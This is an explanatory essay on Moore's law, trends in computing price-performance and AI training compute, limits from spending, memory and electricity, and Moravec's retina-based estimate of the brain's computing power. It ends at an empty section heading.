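# Moore's Law, Game Milestones and the Pace of AI Progress

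## The argument from faster computers to more capable AI

Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies have planned their products around it for decades, and many writers have also used it to forecast artificial intelligence (AI). They estimate how much computing power a human-like mind needs, then project the steady growth of computing power forward to find the year when machines will have that much. People debating these forecasts also cite achievements with known dates, such as the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world chess champion in 1997.

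### What Moore observed

In 1965 Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and wanted to persuade readers of a trade magazine that integrated circuits, which combine many electronic components on one piece of silicon, would make electronics cheap. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explained that the cost per component falls at first as a manufacturer puts more components on a chip, then rises because a larger share of the chips are faulty, so at any given time there is a number of components that minimizes the cost of each. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had roughly doubled every year. Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. He had little evidence for this trend, since he drew his line through only five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's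 *1965*.

The forecast held up well. Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth since 1959, about 65,000-fold on the annual doubling rule, into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, together a factor of 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer circuit and device design. Designers had by then used up most of the wasted space on a chip, so he expected cleverer design to contribute only another factor of four. He concluded that the doubling time might lengthen from one year to two by the end of the decade.

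Moore was right that component counts would slow to doubling every two years, though partly by luck. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006), a history of the idea, traces his 1975 forecast to a type of memory chip that he expected to sell widely. The chip failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and the slowdown came almost at once instead of after five years. Component counts therefore ended up below Moore's projection.

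Moore's law describes a regularity in an industry, and no law of nature fixes its rate. Fortune (2015) reported that Moore called it an economic observation as much as a scientific one. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 Scientific American interview, he described it as partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they had to keep up with the curve to remain competitive and spent what was needed to do so. Intel alone was spending about $2.5 billion a year on research and development, roughly a tenth of the industry's total by his estimate.

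In the interview, Moore also said that he had never given a doubling time of 18 months, the figure many popular accounts attribute to him, usually for the speed of chips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the law to forecast AI in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He stated it as a doubling of processor speed every 18 months, but admitted in a note that nobody was sure exactly what the law was. He proposed restating it as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. This quantity, which economists call price-performance, is more useful for forecasting AI than the number of components on a chip. But claims about its growth need separate evidence, because a chip with twice the components is not necessarily twice as fast or half as expensive per calculation.

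### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal period. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double, then stays constant. If the doubling time is T years, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. Twenty doublings multiply it by 1,048,576, or about a million, and the wait for that million depends heavily on the doubling time:

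| Growth | Doublings | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold (one order of magnitude) | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 5 years | 6.6 years |
| 1,000-fold | 10 | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 20 | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |

Charts of computing power usually have a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal factors, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. Exponential growth appears on such a chart as a straight line, which is easy to extend. But an error of a factor of two is barely visible on a chart that spans ten orders of magnitude.

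Bostrom's forecast depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations per second, about 16 doublings short of 10¹⁷, his upper estimate for simulating a brain. He estimated that a machine that fast would arrive in about 2015 if computing power doubled every 12 months and about 2024 if it doubled every 18. (Strict arithmetic from his starting point gives dates one or two years earlier.) Both doubling times were in use when he wrote.

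### Measuring computing work and ability

Researchers measure the total computing work behind an AI system in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second.

Most of that work happens either in training a system or in running it. During training, a computer adjusts the system's internal numbers, called parameters, until the system does well on example data. Running the system means using it afterwards, to answer a question or choose a move in a game. Training happens before release and can take months, while running the system takes computation each time anyone uses it. Training compute, the total number of operations used in training, is the training time multiplied by the number of processors, their peak speed and the share of that peak they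 achieve in practice, according to a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if they ran for 100 days at 40% of their peak. The largest training runs of 2025 probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the International AI Safety Report, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

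Ability needs different measures, such as benchmarks and milestones. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems with one another and over time. A milestone is a stated level of performance, such as beating the world chess champion, and its date is when an AI system first reaches that level. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The best systems then score so high that the benchmark no longer tells them apart.

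### The forecast as four premises

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and gave one type the label "Moore's law hence AI". Predictions of this type set the arrival of AI at the moment when computers reach some key level, often a property of the brain such as its number of operations per second. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

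1. Computing gets cheaper at a steady rate.
2. AI systems receive computing power at that rate.
3. A known amount of computing power suffices for human-level ability.
4. Ability rises in step with computing power.

It follows that human-level AI will arrive in the year when the curve of computing power reaches the known amount.

Few careful writers have defended the whole chain. The roboticist Hans Moravec came close to the claim about ability when he wrote in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. Bostrom dated only the hardware this way and discussed software separately. The simple version is still worth examining because each premise can fail independently, and the failures do not all shift the predicted date in the same direction.

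The price of computing may not keep falling at a steady rate. Moore himself revised the doubling time to twice its original length after ten years, and Bostrom thought that the law had little predictive power more than about 15 years ahead. A forecast that assumes a steady rate will be too early if prices fall more slowly, and too late if they fall faster. The forecast also depends on which trend the forecaster extends. The Asterisk essay reports that cost per transistor (the basic switch on a chip) stopped falling in 2011, while the number of transistors per chip kept rising.

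Even a perfect forecast of computing prices doesn't show how much computing AI developers will buy. A forecast of AI progress based on prices alone will be too early if budgets shrink and too late if they grow. Asterisk cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute used to train leading systems rose about a hundred-million-fold between 2012 and 2023. Doubling every two years would have produced about a 45-fold increase over those 11 years.

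The amount of computing power that suffices for human-level ability is much less certain than the price of a chip. Bostrom's two estimates for the brain, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, differ by a factor of a thousand. The best argument for forecasts of this kind is that, with exponential growth, a thousand-fold error amounts to only ten doublings, or 10 to 20 years at the rates in the table. In a later essay, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom held that the exact figures did not matter much, since computers would almost certainly reach human-level power well before 2050.

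This defence covers only hardware. How much computing AI needs depends on the program, and better methods can lower the requirement, in which case the forecast is too late. If nobody knows how to write the program, a machine with the power of a brain may do nothing remarkable, and the forecast is too early. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) points out that a forecaster who names a critical level of computing is still asking readers to trust a personal judgement that this level will produce AI. Moore's law does not support that judgement, because it predicts only when the hardware will be available.

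Much of the disagreement is about whether AI's abilities grow with computing power. Armstrong and his co-authors separate "grind", work that yields to effort and money, from "insight", solving problems that need a new idea. Grind is fairly predictable, and they treat Moore's law as its extreme case, because the efforts of a great many engineers average out to a smooth curve. The timing of an insight is much harder to predict. For example, mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, since the nineteenth century, and nobody can say when it will be proved. A forecast from Moore's law assumes that AI needs only grind, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often didn't justify this assumption. In a 2013 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Luke Muehlhauser recalls that the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge based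 predictions on hardware trends in 1993, but noted in a 2003 reprint that sufficient hardware might arrive before the software problem was solved.

Later evidence has strengthened the argument that more computing produces more capable AI, without settling it. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found a smooth relation between training compute and the error a language model makes in predicting text. According to Asterisk's summary, ten times the compute lowers that error by about 11%. Forecasters can therefore estimate in advance how much more compute will reduce a model's error, but not how much more the model will be able to do as a result. Models can also become more capable without more training compute. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Transformer, 2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl attributed that year's large gains on hard mathematics and science questions mostly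 to causes other than larger training runs. A forecast based on training compute alone would have predicted those gains later than they came.

Errors in different premises can also cancel out. A forecaster who underestimates both the budgets and the difficulty of the software may name the right year, much as Moore got the right doubling time in 1975 from a product that failed, so one correct date is weak evidence for the reasoning behind it. Current forecasters who work from computing power tend to use separate trends for processors, investment and training compute. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from these forecasters' models for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, now fall in the 2030s. They consider the computing trends informative but want outsiders to test the models'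 core assumptions much more rigorously than anyone has so far.

### Why milestones entered the debate

Components, prices, budgets and FLOP are all inputs, so charting them does not show whether a machine can hold a conversation or play a decent game of chess. Testing the claim that ability keeps pace with computing power also requires dated observations of ability, and milestones were the earliest available.

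They also let forecasters find out when their predictions are wrong. Armstrong and Sotala draw on research showing that experts judge poorly when they get no feedback. People who predict human-level AI get almost none, because no such machine has ever existed. A prediction about a nearer and narrower achievement can be checked within a forecaster's career. Alan Turing's 1950 estimate could at least be checked in 2000. Armstrong and Sotala give it as a 30% pass rate by that year on his test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.

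It is harder to establish what a milestone implies about progress toward human-level AI. Muehlhauser argued that a measure could be used to forecast AI only if progress on it was regular enough to extrapolate and a given score reliably implied that human-level AI had arrived. In 2013 he knew of no measure that met both conditions. Chess came closest to meeting the first, with decades of steady improvement, but a program could become world champion and be unable to do anything else. A milestone's date also doesn't show what caused the achievement. Deep Blue's victory established when a machine first beat the reigning champion in a match, but the result alone didn't show how much of the machine's strength came from faster chips rather than better programming.

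## Transistor counts, the price of computing, and the computing power used in AI

Writers use "Moore's law" for at least three trends: growth in the number of transistors on a chip, in the amount of computation a dollar buys, and in the amount of computation used in AI systems. Transistor counts have doubled about every two years. By recent estimates, the computation a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 to 2.6 years, while the computation used to train leading language models has doubled about every five months since 2020. Forecasts based on Moore's law assume that the price of computing falls steadily and that the computation used in AI systems grows at the same rate.

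### Why smaller transistors stopped making chips faster

For about thirty years, manufacturers who shrank a transistor also made it faster and cut its use of power. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM set out the reason in 1974, and engineers now call the relationship Dennard scaling. Suppose a manufacturer divides every length in a transistor, and the voltage that drives it, by the same factor k:

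- The transistor covers 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit on the chip.
- It switches k times as fast, because the charge that has to move shrinks more than the current that moves it.
- Each switch takes 1/k³ of the former energy. That energy is proportional to the transistor's capacitance (its ability to store charge), which falls by k, and to the square of the voltage, which falls by k².
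- The transistor's power is the energy per switch multiplied by the number of switches per second, so it falls to 1/k².

Power and area therefore fall by the same factor, so a square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before. With k at about 1.4, one generation of shrinking doubled the number of transistors and raised their speed by 40% without making the chip hotter. Existing programs ran faster on the new chip without changes.

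This stopped in the mid-2000s because manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage much. A transistor built for a very low voltage doesn't turn off completely, so current leaks through it all the time. The leakage grows exponentially as designers reduce the voltage at which the transistor turns on. If the voltage stays fixed, the energy per switch falls only by k. A chip with twice as many transistors running 40% faster would give off twice as much heat per square millimetre, and 40% more even at an unchanged speed. Designers therefore stopped raising the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. Asterisk reports that clock speeds have been flat since 2004, although transistors kept shrinking.

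Designers then put several processors, called cores, on one chip so that it could do more operations in each step. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip most AI developers use to train their systems, has thousands of simple cores that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Extra cores help little when a program has to finish one operation before it can start the next. But training a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is easy to divide among cores. AI therefore lost less from the end of Dennard scaling than most software did.

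Specialised chips gave a further gain. Google designed its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) for the arithmetic of neural networks. According to Asterisk, the third generation performed two to four times as many operations per second as Nvidia's V100, a widely used GPU, even though Google's manufacturer used an older process with larger transistors.

AI developers also found that their systems work well with less precise numbers, and have gone from 32 bits per number to 8 or 4. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that halving the number of bits doubles the number of operations a chip can do, so going from 32 bits to 4 increases it about eightfold. There is little or no room for further cuts, so a forecaster who extends the past growth in chip speed may be counting on a gain that developers have mostly used up.

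Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Over 20 years, peak chip speed grew 90,000-fold, while the rate at which ordinary memory delivers data grew 30-fold, according to a 2023 essay in Asterisk. Processors spend part of each training run waiting for data, and developers achieve only 30% to 75% of the peak speed. By the essay's calculation, if memory were the binding constraint, training compute could grow at most threefold by 2030 before the waiting became unacceptably long. At the growth rate that Epoch AI now reports, a threefold increase takes about eight months. Chip makers have eased the problem with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips with many more connections to the processor but costs considerably more than ordinary memory.

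### How fast the price of computing has fallen

Epoch AI estimated price-performance by dividing the combined speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the amount buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. It found growth of 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch measured speed as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip doesn't count as faster just because it switches to shorter numbers.

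Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimated growth rate depends on how the trend line is drawn. Performance per dollar was about 2.5 times as high in the last quarter as in the first, which implies growth of 40% a year instead of 49%. The data cover only twelve quarters and one major change of chip generation, so they are weak evidence for a long-term forecast.

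Estimates over longer periods tend to be lower. According to Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, reached a similar figure for leading data-centre hardware. Epoch AI says that estimate includes each GPU's share of the cost of its server, which buyers also have to pay for. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use 1.5-fold a year, which they describe as the rate of the past six decades.

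The rate has varied considerably within those decades. Grace (2017), writing for the research project AI Impacts, found that computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years, but that a tenfold drop in price now seemed to take about twelve. She called the underlying price data a mess and the finding tentative. Where a source gives only a yearly rate or only a doubling time, the other figure in the table is calculated from it.

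| Estimate | What it covers | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, earlier trend | Computing in general, over a couple of decades | 1.8× | 1.2 years |
| Grace, recent trend | GPUs and other processors, years before 2017 | 1.2× | 3.6 years |
| Rahman | Leading data-centre GPUs with their servers | 1.3× | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, by chip generation | AI chips since the early 2010s | 1.3× | 2.5 years |
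| Epoch AI, by chips sold | AI chips bought from 2023 to 2025 | 1.5× | 1.7 years |
| Genewein and colleagues | Computing hardware over six decades | 1.5× | 1.7 years |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as the price. Most AI hardware spending goes to Nvidia, which charges a high margin. Google has its TPUs made for its own use, and according to Epoch AI's figures, its TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold at the end of 2025. Epoch AI warns that this comparison favors Google because it uses Google's procurement cost but Nvidia's selling price. Even so, a change in Nvidia's margin could shift average price-performance without any change in technology.

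The estimates also use peak speeds from chip specifications, which can differ a lot from actual performance on a given task. Growth of 1.3 to 1.5 times a year is a reasonable summary of the past decade when averaged over several chip generations, but it does not mean that computing gets 30% to 50% cheaper every year.

### The dispute over whether Moore's law has ended

People who say that Moore's law has ended usually point to the cost of a transistor or the physical limits on its size. Moore's 1965 article was about cheap components, and the cost per transistor has not fallen since 2011. Asterisk cites industry estimates that this cost has risen to levels last seen around 2005.

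Physical limits strengthen this case. Random motion from heat can flip a transistor that needs too little energy to switch. A 2015 estimate put the shortest workable gate, the part that turns the current on and off, at 4 to 5 nanometres for silicon, and Asterisk expected the industry to reach that length by 2030. (Names such as "3-nanometre" refer to manufacturing generations, not gate lengths.) The wavelength of the light used to print circuits also limits how fine their lines can be. Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry's planning body, predicted that printing with light would reach its limit around 2029.

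The opposing case begins with the continued growth in the number of transistors per chip. Manufacturers can also stack transistors in layers instead of shrinking them, and according to Asterisk, stacking and better packaging could raise density at least tenfold by 2030. Heat makes stacking harder because the middle layers are difficult to cool. Other materials might allow shorter gates than silicon does, but making billions of such transistors on a chip is much harder than making one in a laboratory.

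The price of a computation matters more for AI forecasts than the price of a transistor, and it kept falling after 2011. Nvidia's leading chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip did 17 times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's overview. Designers got more computation out of each transistor. In 1975, Moore had similarly credited part of the early growth to cleverer design. Price-performance grew faster from 2023 to 2025 than it had on average since the early 2010s, so data through 2025 do not support the claim that progress in AI hardware has stalled.

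Six decades of falling prices are not strong evidence about the 2030s, because several of the causes will have changed. Designers could gain from lower precision only once, and specialising chips for neural networks probably has limits too. If transistors also stop shrinking around 2030, keeping up even 1.3-fold growth will require stacking or new kinds of switches to work at scale.

### Memory prices in 2026

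Computing can also become more expensive when demand exceeds what factories can supply. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, forecast in February that contract prices for conventional DRAM, the main working memory of computers, would rise by 90% to 95% in the first quarter. In July, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast a further rise of 13% to 18% in the third quarter.

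The price of a 16-gigabit DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year surge*. The same article reports that worldwide DRAM revenue was 369% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, while the amount of memory shipped grew by only about 4%.

AI chips use HBM instead of ordinary DRAM, but the two compete for the same production capacity. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* explains that suppliers have moved production toward HBM because it earns more. HBM is the most expensive part of an AI chip, so its price directly affects the price of computing. TechRadar quotes an analyst who expected the price of the newest generation to approach $4 per gigabit, about twice the price of DRAM.

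Epoch AI's price-performance series ends in the fourth quarter of 2025, before most of this increase in memory prices. Price-performance quite possibly grew slowly in 2026, or even fell for some buyers. Memory has gone through shortages and gluts before, so one expensive year would not establish a new long-term trend. But a forecaster who applied a 49% improvement to 2026 would be assuming that better chips had fully made up for more expensive memory, and the series offers no evidence of that.

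### Cheaper computers and shrinking budgets, 1960 to 1990

AI researchers may not use more computing power even when it gets cheaper. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, estimated that the computing power available to individual AI programs stayed near one MIPS (one million instructions per second) from about 1960 to 1990. He thought that was barely the power of an insect's nervous system. Over the same period, computing power per dollar rose about a thousandfold every 20 years.

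Moravec's explanation was that researchers bought cheaper and cheaper machines. In the mid-1960s, generous defence funding gave them access to $10 million supercomputers. They had to use $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. This thousandfold fall in the price of the typical machine roughly cancelled the growth in computing power per dollar. Meanwhile, the number of machines grew greatly, so the field's total computing power could increase even though each program had no more than before.

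By the 1990s researchers were using personal computers that cost a few thousand dollars, and the price had little further to fall. The computing power available to each AI program then rose as the technology improved, from 10 MIPS in 1993 to more than 100 in 1997. Computer chess had avoided the long stall in computing power because its prestige attracted large companies and designers of special machines.

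Moravec also concluded that the new power explained why machines had suddenly begun to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country. The timing fits, but it doesn't show how much of the progress came from faster hardware and how much from three decades of work on methods. His MIPS figures are also rough, and he was arguing that computing power sets the pace of AI. The point about budgets needs less evidence. A forecaster in 1960 could have predicted the price of computing correctly for 30 years and still misjudged the power available to an AI program by a factor of ten thousand or more.

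*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) differs from Moravec's account of the same decades. Using estimates for more than 100 notable systems, it found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law. Both findings can be right, because training compute also grows when runs last longer, and Moravec counted only the speed of the machine. But the dataset includes too few early systems to say with much confidence how quickly AI's use of computing grew before 1990.

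Sevilla and colleagues date the start of the deep learning era, when neural networks with many layers became the dominant method, to about 2010. They found that training compute then doubled about every six months. They also identify a separate large-scale era starting in late 2015, in which companies trained some models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time. Because budgets had begun to grow quickly, AI's use of computing rose much faster than the price of computing fell.

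### "AI and Compute" and the argument about spending

OpenAI's May 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* found that the compute used in the largest AI projects had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, which is nearly 11-fold growth a year. The 2019 essay *On AI and Compute* describes this finding and the responses of Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel, researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The essay's author had first seen the result as a sign that powerful AI was closer than expected, but Carey and Garfinkel saw reasons to conclude the opposite.

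Carey pointed out that the amount of computing a dollar buys was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute used in these projects, so the trend came mostly from larger budgets. Projects would soon become too expensive even for companies the size of Google and Amazon. According to the essay, the trend could last at most about two and a half years from March 2019, until the autumn of 2021. It could end sooner if companies held their research budgets steady, because AI would then have to take money from their other research.

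Observers already had a view of how much AI had improved since 2012. Garfinkel argued that learning this improvement had taken tens of thousands of times more compute should lead them to conclude that each increase in compute produces less progress than they had thought. On this argument, progress would slow if growth in compute slowed.

The essay's reply to Garfinkel treats capability as the product of compute and algorithm quality. If compute is higher than people believed, then either algorithms are worse or AI is more capable than they believed. Garfinkel's conclusion follows if observers can judge AI's current capability accurately. The essay expresses doubt that they can, which leaves some room to revise the estimate of capability upward, but it concedes that lowering the estimate of algorithm quality is probably the right default.

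A commenter on the essay raised a different objection, disputing that the supply of computing limits AI. The commenter argued that if AI companies would pay for huge numbers of processors, chip makers would build more factories, and total computing power could grow much faster than the number of transistors on a chip.

Carey was right that OpenAI's trend could not last. The essay gives about 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that DeepMind released in October 2017. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.5 months, it would have reached about 10³¹ FLOP by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run and estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is roughly 20,000 times less than the trend implied.

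But spending did not level off. The essay predicted that once the trend ended, developers of larger projects would have to wait for computing to get cheaper. It used Google's research budget of just over $20 billion a year to indicate what a very large company could afford. Anthropic, which did not exist then, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. AI companies raised the money from customers and investors, so they did not have to take it from other research. The commenter was also right. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, far faster than the number of transistors on a chip.

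Garfinkel's argument is harder to check. AI systems have improved a lot since 2018, but methods improved along with compute, so the gains do not show how much each increase in compute contributed. His warning that progress would slow when growth in compute slowed has not been fully tested either, because that growth has only slowed from 11-fold a year to about fivefold.

### How much of the growth comes from spending

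Since 2020, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The total increase is about 10,000-fold. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* (2024) gave a similar rate, four- to fivefold a year, for 2010 to May 2024, so the trend has been unusually stable for this field.

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Dividing the 5-fold annual growth in compute by 3.5 leaves about 1.4, which is consistent with the growth in price-performance. Measured in doublings, spending accounts for more than three-quarters of the growth and cheaper computing for the rest. Developers used the money mainly to run more chips in parallel, and also to train for longer.

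A worked example shows what this means for a forecast. Genewein and colleagues multiply growth of 1.5-fold a year in price-performance by growth of 2.5-fold in hardware investment. The product is 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth they report for the largest training runs over the past decade. The time needed for 1,000 times more compute is the logarithm of 1,000 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor:

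| Price-performance growth | Investment grows 2.5× a year | Investment stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× a year | 5.2 years | 17.0 years |
| 1.3× a year | 5.9 years | 26.3 years |

The disagreement over price-performance shifts the date of a thousandfold increase by only about eight months if investment keeps growing this fast, but by nine years if investment stays flat. Intermediate cases are more likely than either of these. If investment grew 2.5-fold a year for three years and then stopped growing, the increase would take about ten years at the higher rate of price-performance improvement. If budgets per project shrank as fast as computing got cheaper, as in Moravec's long stall, the increase would never happen.

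The computing power used in AI has therefore not tracked Moore's law. From 1960 to 1990, AI programs used much less computing power than its falling price alone would have allowed, and since about 2010 they have used much more. A forecast for the next decade depends mainly on how long spending can keep growing.

### Limits on money, chips and electricity

A thousandfold increase in 5.2 years would require 120 times as much yearly investment, with cheaper computing providing the remaining factor of about eight. Epoch AI reports that capital expenditure on AI, including buildings and equipment as well as chips, is already approaching $1 trillion a year. 120 times that is $120 trillion, about as much as the world economy produces in a year. Total investment therefore cannot keep growing 2.5-fold a year for that long.

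There are signs that growth in AI computing power has already slowed. The quarterly figures behind Epoch AI's price-performance estimate add up to about $39 billion of spending on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. Spending therefore tripled in 2024 but grew only 1.6-fold in 2025. Growth in new computing capacity fell from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold afterwards. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If investment keeps growing 1.6-fold a year and price-performance 1.5-fold, a thousandfold increase in computing power would take nearly eight years.

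The largest cloud companies are also nearing the limit of what they can pay for from their own income. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 analysis projecting that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point, companies have to borrow, draw on savings or raise money from shareholders. They can do this for years if investors expect large profits, but investors can change their minds quickly.

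The leading AI developers can grow faster than the industry for a while because they do not yet use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If the computing power used in each year's training run grows fivefold while new computing capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of that new capacity doubles every year. Starting at 1%, and with no increase in the length of the runs, that share would reach 100% in less than seven years. Once the leading developers use a large share of the world's AI chips, their growth will depend on how fast the world makes more.

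Chip production is slow to expand. Nearly all leading AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on a single Dutch company, ASML, for its most complex machines. Fortune (2026) notes that a new chip factory can cost tens of billions of dollars and take several years to build. Manufacturers hesitate to build too many because they would bear the loss if demand collapsed.

Memory may be the tightest constraint for the next few years. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that SK Hynix, one of the three main DRAM producers, has sold out through 2029, and cites a forecast that DRAM production capacity will grow by 50% from 2026 to 2028. Engadget cites a projection that AI data centres already take about 70% of the world's DRAM. Even if phones, cars and personal computers got none, the supply for AI could only about double by 2028, while new computing capacity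 would grow about sixfold over those two years at its present rate. More efficient use of memory could close part of the gap, and analysts' forecasts of this market are often wrong, but on these figures the present growth rate looks hard to sustain.

Electricity use rises with spending. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, and computation per watt has doubled about every 2.7 years. Computation per dollar has improved at close to the same rate, so each dollar spent on chips adds roughly as much power demand as before. By late 2025 AI data centres could draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. A 120-fold increase in yearly chip purchases would push that into the thousands of gigawatts. All the world's power stations produce about 3,500 gigawatts on average.

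Companies have so far built data centres faster than many people expected. The record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 80,000 for the record holder in August 2024. Companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, less time than a new chip factory usually takes. Epoch AI expects the growth in training compute, costs and data-centre power to continue through 2030. This is possible if leading developers take a growing share of the chips, but it leaves much less room for the same growth in the following decade.

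## Forecasts based on matching the brain's computing power

Even a forecaster who knew how much computing power AI developers would buy each year would need to know how much human-level AI requires. Nobody has built such a system, so forecasters have usually based their estimates on the human brain. Some of their forecasts got the hardware roughly right, but the date when enough hardware is available doesn't determine when anyone will know how to write the program.

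### Moravec's calculation from the retina

Moravec based his 1998 estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it better than most of the brain, and roboticists had written vision programs that did a similar job. He reasoned as follows:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each carries a signal about edges or motion in one small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images per second, so it makes about ten million detections per second.
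2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If all brain tissue does as much computing for its size, matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.
4. Machines with human-like abilities make economic sense only when they cost less than people, say about $1,000. Computers at that price would reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s.

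Scaling up by size is the weakest part of this calculation. By Moravec's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, or 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neuron count would lower the requirement to one million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate. The retina's job is also simpler than most of what the brain does, so a conversion rate that holds for detecting edges may not hold for planning or language.

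Moravec assumed that efficient programs could reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each cell. His figure allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to imitate a real one. If the details inside each neuron matter, the figure will need to be much higher.

Moravec offered two checks on the result, one based on the chess computer Deep Blue and the other on memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. With his estimate of 100 million MIPS, that is one megabyte per MIPS, the usual ratio in computers. But the one byte was a guess, and Moravec explained that computers have this ratio because customers keep choosing it, so the agreement is weak evidence for his estimate.

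The date also depends on how quickly computing power per dollar doubles. According to Moravec, $1,000 bought about 1 MIPS in 1990. Yearly doubling from there gives roughly 100 MIPS in 1997, a millionth of his estimate for the brain. Closing that gap takes 20 doublings, which would end in 2017 with a doubling time of 12 months, in 2027 with 18 months and in 2037 with 24 months. Moravec believed that the doubling time was 24 months in the period after World War II, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. His forecast of the 2020s fits the 18-month rate better than the 12-month rate he considered current.

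### What Moravec predicted for 2010

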